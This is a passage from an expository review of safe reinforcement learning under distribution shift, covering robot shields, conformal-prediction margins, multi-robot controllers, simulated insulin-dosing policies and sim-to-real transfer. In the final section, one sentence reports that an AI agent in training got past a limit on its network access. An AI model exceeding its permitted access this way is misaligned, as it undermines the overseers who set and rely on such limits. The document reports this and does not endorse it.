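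With this change, the agent earned more reward than the other methods in the grids with one and three lines of lava, though its results varied widely between the three runs in the harder grids. It entered lava much less often than agents with no safety mechanism, but more often than the agent under the old restriction, which rarely entered lava because it hardly went anywhere.

The network was trained on the grid with one line of lava, and the action values came partly from the grids with one and two lines, so only the grid with three lines was new to both. The agent also has to make bad moves in the new grid before it has any states to compare with, so this method would not suit a danger that is fatal the first time.

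### More robots and more obstacles

A safety rule with no learned parts has nothing that could be fitted too closely to an old layout. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, combined such a rule with a learned planner. The planner gives each robot a series of nearby targets. A fixed controller then adjusts the robot's movement so that its distance from each of its nearest neighbours satisfies

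$$\|p_i-p_j\|\;\ge\; r+d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where p_i and p_j are the two positions, r is the safety radius, d₀ is a fixed margin, v is the speed at which the two are approaching each other, and a is the available braking. The last term is the stopping distance that also appeared in the barrier function for a braking robot.

Guo and colleagues trained the planner on six simulated tasks with three robots and either three or six obstacles. In tests, between 98.6% and 99.9% of the robots stayed safe throughout a run. Without the learned planner, the fixed controller kept at least 96.9% safe, but far fewer robots reached their goals in most tasks. In one drone task, the success rate fell from 94% to 43%. Safety in these tests therefore came mainly from the fixed controller.

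They then increased the number of robots or obstacles to as many as 21 without enlarging the map. Their plots show that safety rates stayed close to 100%, while the learned methods they compared with got worse as the number of robots grew. Harms and colleagues likewise gave their network only inputs that describe the robot's surroundings and motion. After training on simulated obstacles, the network flew a real drone in a forest.

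A safety rate measured per robot can understate how often a group has a failure. If 99.8% of robots stay safe and their failures are independent, a group of three has a 0.6% chance of at least one failure, and a group of 21 has a 4.1% chance. For robots moving on a flat surface, the proof also assumes that at most two neighbours are exactly at the distance limit at the same time, because a robot that controls only two directions of movement cannot always satisfy three limits at once. Crowding makes this assumption more likely to fail. Guo and colleagues attributed the remaining violations to the time between control updates, to neighbours that the controller left out, and to things the robots could not observe.

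### Working out the physics on the way

A robot on an unfamiliar floor may slide farther than expected. A robust shield can allow for this by using the worst case within a chosen range of floor conditions, but a wide range restricts the robot more than necessary, and a narrow one may not include the new floor. A guide policy has a similar weakness because training fixes how it responds.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, had the agent work out how its environment behaves from its most recent moves. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

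$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Each g_i is a neural network that has learned one pattern of movement from earlier data. The networks stay fixed, and the agent fits the weights b_i to what it has just observed. Suppose one network predicts that a braking robot slides 10 cm, and another predicts 50 cm. If the robot slides 20 cm, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce that result, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. The agent does not need to identify the friction. Fitting a few weights is quick, and they indicate to the policy what kind of environment it is in.

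### Setting the margin by conformal prediction

The prediction can still be wrong, so the shield needs a margin. Conformal prediction calculates one from past errors. Suppose the agent has recorded 99 prediction errors. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It is therefore no larger than the 98th smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 98%. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of errors.

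If that 98th error is 3 cm, the shield uses 3 cm as its bound. It subtracts the bound twice from the predicted distance to a hazard, once for the robot's own state and once for its surroundings. If an action is predicted to bring the robot to 10 cm from a hazard, the subtraction leaves 4 cm, and the shield allows the action. If the floor becomes slippery and the bound rises to 6 cm, the result for the same action is −2 cm, and the shield blocks it.

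A change of floor also violates the assumption that old and new errors come from the same conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore used an adaptive version, which keeps adjusting the bound so that only about 2% of errors exceed it in the long run. But it can adjust only after errors have occurred, so the robot is still using the margin for a dry floor when it first slides on ice.

To save computing time, the shield does not intervene when the robot is far enough from danger. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts one or two steps ahead, and picks at random from the safest actions that pass the safety check. If none passes, it takes the action with the best safety score.

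Kwon and colleagues also proved a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

$$\text{share of unsafe steps}\;\le\;\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

Here δ is the chosen failure rate of the prediction bound, and ε̄ covers the risk that remains when the bound is right, for instance because no safe action is available. With δ = 2%, the limit is 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 if ε̄ = 0 and 69 if ε̄ = 5%. If an unsafe state could be fatal, the limit would need to be much stricter. Nobody knows ε̄ in advance for a new environment, and the theorem applies only to physics drawn from the same distribution as in training.

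### Results with unfamiliar friction and gravity

Kwon and colleagues used two simulated robots in four tasks, such as reaching a target or pushing an object while avoiding hazards. In training, they drew values between 0.3 and 1.7 for gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. In the tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Alongside the shield, they changed training to discourage the policy from choosing actions with a high expected future cost.

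The adaptive method was compared with six others that received the true values of the hidden parameters. Across the tasks, the plots show the adaptive method at or near the best combination of high return and few violations. The methods that kept violations equally low earned less reward. Using only the shield, or only the change to training, gave less consistent results.

The comparison is stronger because the competitors had information that the adaptive agent had to infer. But the tests changed the physics and the number of obstacles at the same time, so they don't show how much difficulty each change caused. Each method had only three trained policies per task and robot. The new physics values were fairly close to the old ones, and Kwon and colleagues warned that the shield may degrade or fail if the earlier data cover extreme conditions poorly.

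The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. The agent also needs suitable data before it starts. Here, an ordinary PPO policy had collected 1,000 episodes in simulation, where its mistakes did no damage.

### Diabetes policies on new patients

The same action can have different effects on different people, just as it can on different floors. A dose of insulin, for example, lowers blood glucose more in some people than in others, and a treatment policy cannot observe the reasons directly. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight constrained learning algorithms on simulated patients that were not included in training.

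The simulated patients had type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. Each group included children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained every algorithm on a single patient and tested it on nine others. The agent recommended insulin doses and meals, which the patient did not always accept. Training episodes lasted one day and tests lasted seven.

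The main measure is the share of time that glucose stays in the healthy range, between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The first two results columns show performance without a shield. The others show performance on unseen patients with a shield, then the change in percentage points that the shield made.

| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Type 1, shield | Type 2 with pump, shield | Type 2 without pump, shield |
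|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 86.5% (+6.9) | 84.3% (+12.7) | 80.3% (+0.9) |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% (+7.8) | 86.5% (+8.0) | 85.6% (+11.8) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
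| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 82.6% (+3.1) | 76.7% (+3.5) | 79.7% (+5.4) |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

PCPO never learned to treat even its training patients. For the other seven algorithms, time in the healthy glucose range was between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points lower on new patients than on training patients. A 10-point drop means another 2.4 hours a day outside the range. The training targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5, where the index rises as glucose moves towards dangerous levels. On average, all seven met both targets on their training patients but missed both on new patients.

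Training on only one patient makes this a severe test. It shows that meeting a constraint in training can be a poor predictor of meeting it with the next patient, but not how large the gap between training and new patients would be after training on a hundred different patients.

### A shield that adapts to the patient

The shield works on the same principle as the adaptive one for robots. Its model combines several learned patterns of glucose change, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. It predicts glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely doses, combined with each possible meal. The long horizon matters because insulin acts slowly, and several doses that each look harmless can together lower glucose dangerously. The shield lowers the probability of any action whose forecast comes too close to an unhealthy level.

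With PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, the shield raised time in range by 13 to 14 points for type 2 patients with a pump, but by only 4 to 8 points for the other two groups. With the shield and PPO-Lagrangian, glucose was still outside the healthy range for about 1.7 hours a day in type 2 patients with a pump, 3.5 hours in type 1 patients, and 4.4 hours in type 2 patients without a pump.

Based on averages for each of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, only 2 combinations met both training targets without the shield, compared with 14 with it. For type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose swing more widely under three of the algorithms, although time in range improved.

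Kwon and colleagues compared the predictive shield with a simpler one that followed fixed glucose and insulin thresholds. The simpler shield often did worse than no shield. A large insulin dose for high glucose could push glucose too low, and the shield would then recommend food, which raised glucose again. The fixed rules did better than the predictive shield only when the policy was poor, because the predictive shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours.

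### Why the forecast is off between 60 and 80

When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin without using the forecast. At 80 or above, it penalises any action forecast to bring glucose below 80. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the policy.

Kwon and colleagues turned the forecast off in this range because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrates. This is unsurprising because at a reading of 78, the forecast already starts below 80, so every action would fail the test.

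The choice leaves a range of glucose levels unchecked where a check would be useful. Low glucose begins below 70, so half of that range is already unhealthy, and the policy may be treating a patient quite unlike the one it trained on.

The accompanying proof does not show that the restrictions hold in an environment the agent has not seen. It shows that if the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high with a given probability, an action that passes the 80 mg/dL threshold keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. This covers only actions that the shield has checked and passed, and the shield makes a bad action less likely without ruling it out. In tests, the model's average error was 2.8 mg/dL, but an average doesn't show how often an error exceeds 10.

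All the patients were simulated, so these results are not evidence that the method would treat real patients safely. Kwon and colleagues called for validation with clinical data. Minjae Kwon and Lu Feng also worked on *Adaptive Shielding*, so the two studies do not independently support shields that adapt in this way. Their co-author Josephine Lamp works for Dexcom, a company that makes glucose monitors.

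### When the sensor changes

A sensor that works well in one environment may work poorly in another, which can make a speed limit based on its range unsafe. Mannucci and colleagues' quadrotor detected walls from 2.5 metres away and could avoid them by braking alone at speeds up to about 0.98 metres per second. If dust shortened the sensor's range to 1.25 metres, the highest safe speed would fall to about 0.66 metres per second. A quadrotor flying at the old limit would still need 2.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall.

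According to Kwon and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues (2024) and Scarbro and colleagues (2025) used adaptive conformal prediction to account for noisy perception and model errors. Kwon and colleagues say that such shields reduce violations while the dynamics stay the same, but that the formal guarantees often do not hold when the dynamics change.

Conformal prediction works for perception only if the agent can measure its perception errors. Suppose a scanner overestimates every distance by half a metre. The agent predicts that it will be 2 metres from a wall, moves, and reads 2 metres, although the true distance is 1.5. The measured error is zero, so the margin does not widen. To detect the mistake, the agent needs an independent measurement, such as one from a second sensor.

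Random noise is easier to handle than a scanner that always reads too far. Harms and colleagues, for instance, kept the shortest reading in each direction, which helps with noise but does not help when every reading is too long.

### From simulation to real robots

Moving from a simulator to a real machine can change the physics and the sensors at once. A common way to prepare is to vary both during training, in the hope that the real machine will fall within the range covered. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) varied friction, disturbances and position errors when training a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, and drag, thrust and control delays when training a Crazyflie drone.

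Their restriction applies to changes in the policy instead of single actions. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO proposes a change to the policy's parameters. The algorithm then looks for the closest change that satisfies a safety condition:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\min_{\xi}\;\|\xi-\xi_{\text{PPO}}\|^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V_1+\nabla V_1^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^{2}\le 0.$$

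V₁ measures how far the policy's expected safety cost is above its limit, so it is negative when the policy is within the limit. The gradient term predicts how a change ξ would affect that cost, and the last term allows for errors in this prediction when the change is large. α and β are positive constants. As with a barrier function, the policy may change quickly while it is far from the limit but must change more slowly as it gets closer.

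In simulated training, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with substantially fewer violations than with plain PPO. One restriction was to keep the base of its body at least 0.4 metres above the floor when squatting. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well on squatting, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

The finished policies then ran on the real robots without further training. Mestres and colleagues reported that the humanoid kept to its height limits when squatting and crawling, while plain PPO did not. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues did not say how many trials they ran, so the results show that the transfer can work but not how often it fails. No separate shield checked the learned policy's actions on the hardware, so its safety depended on whether training had covered the right conditions.

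They also acknowledged that several conditions of their proofs did not hold in the experiments. One condition is that each policy update uses enough simulated episodes, and the number required grows with the number of policy parameters. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters. Even with fairly loose settings (an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and gradient entries no larger than 1), the formula requires more than 500 million complete episodes per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each, about half a second of a ten-second episode.

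The step size was also outside the proven range, and Mestres and colleagues had no tight limits on the systematic errors in their estimates, which the safety bound depends on. They noted that the policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees. That is encouraging, but confidence in these robots then has to come from testing, as with any other trained policy.

### New kinds of danger

None of these experiments introduced a kind of danger that the restriction was not designed to handle. Adaptive Shielding was tested with more obstacles and the multi-robot controller with more robots, but both could already calculate the distance to them. The new lava grids contained only more lava. In the diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues said that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong, and encouraged further tests with rare events. Restrictions on software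 can also fail in ways their designers did not plan for. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in training had got past a limit on its network access.

Adapting to new physics is not enough to avoid a hazard like the live cable on the grid. Conformal prediction widens the margin when the robot's movements become harder to predict, but the cable does not affect those movements until the robot touches it. The classifier of Entezami and colleagues has no input for cables, so its output would be the same whether or not one was there. The image network of Doan and colleagues would receive a picture of the cable, but it has learned only to separate lava from safe floor, so its output for the cable can't be known in advance. If the agent survived one bad contact, it could add the cable to its stored examples.
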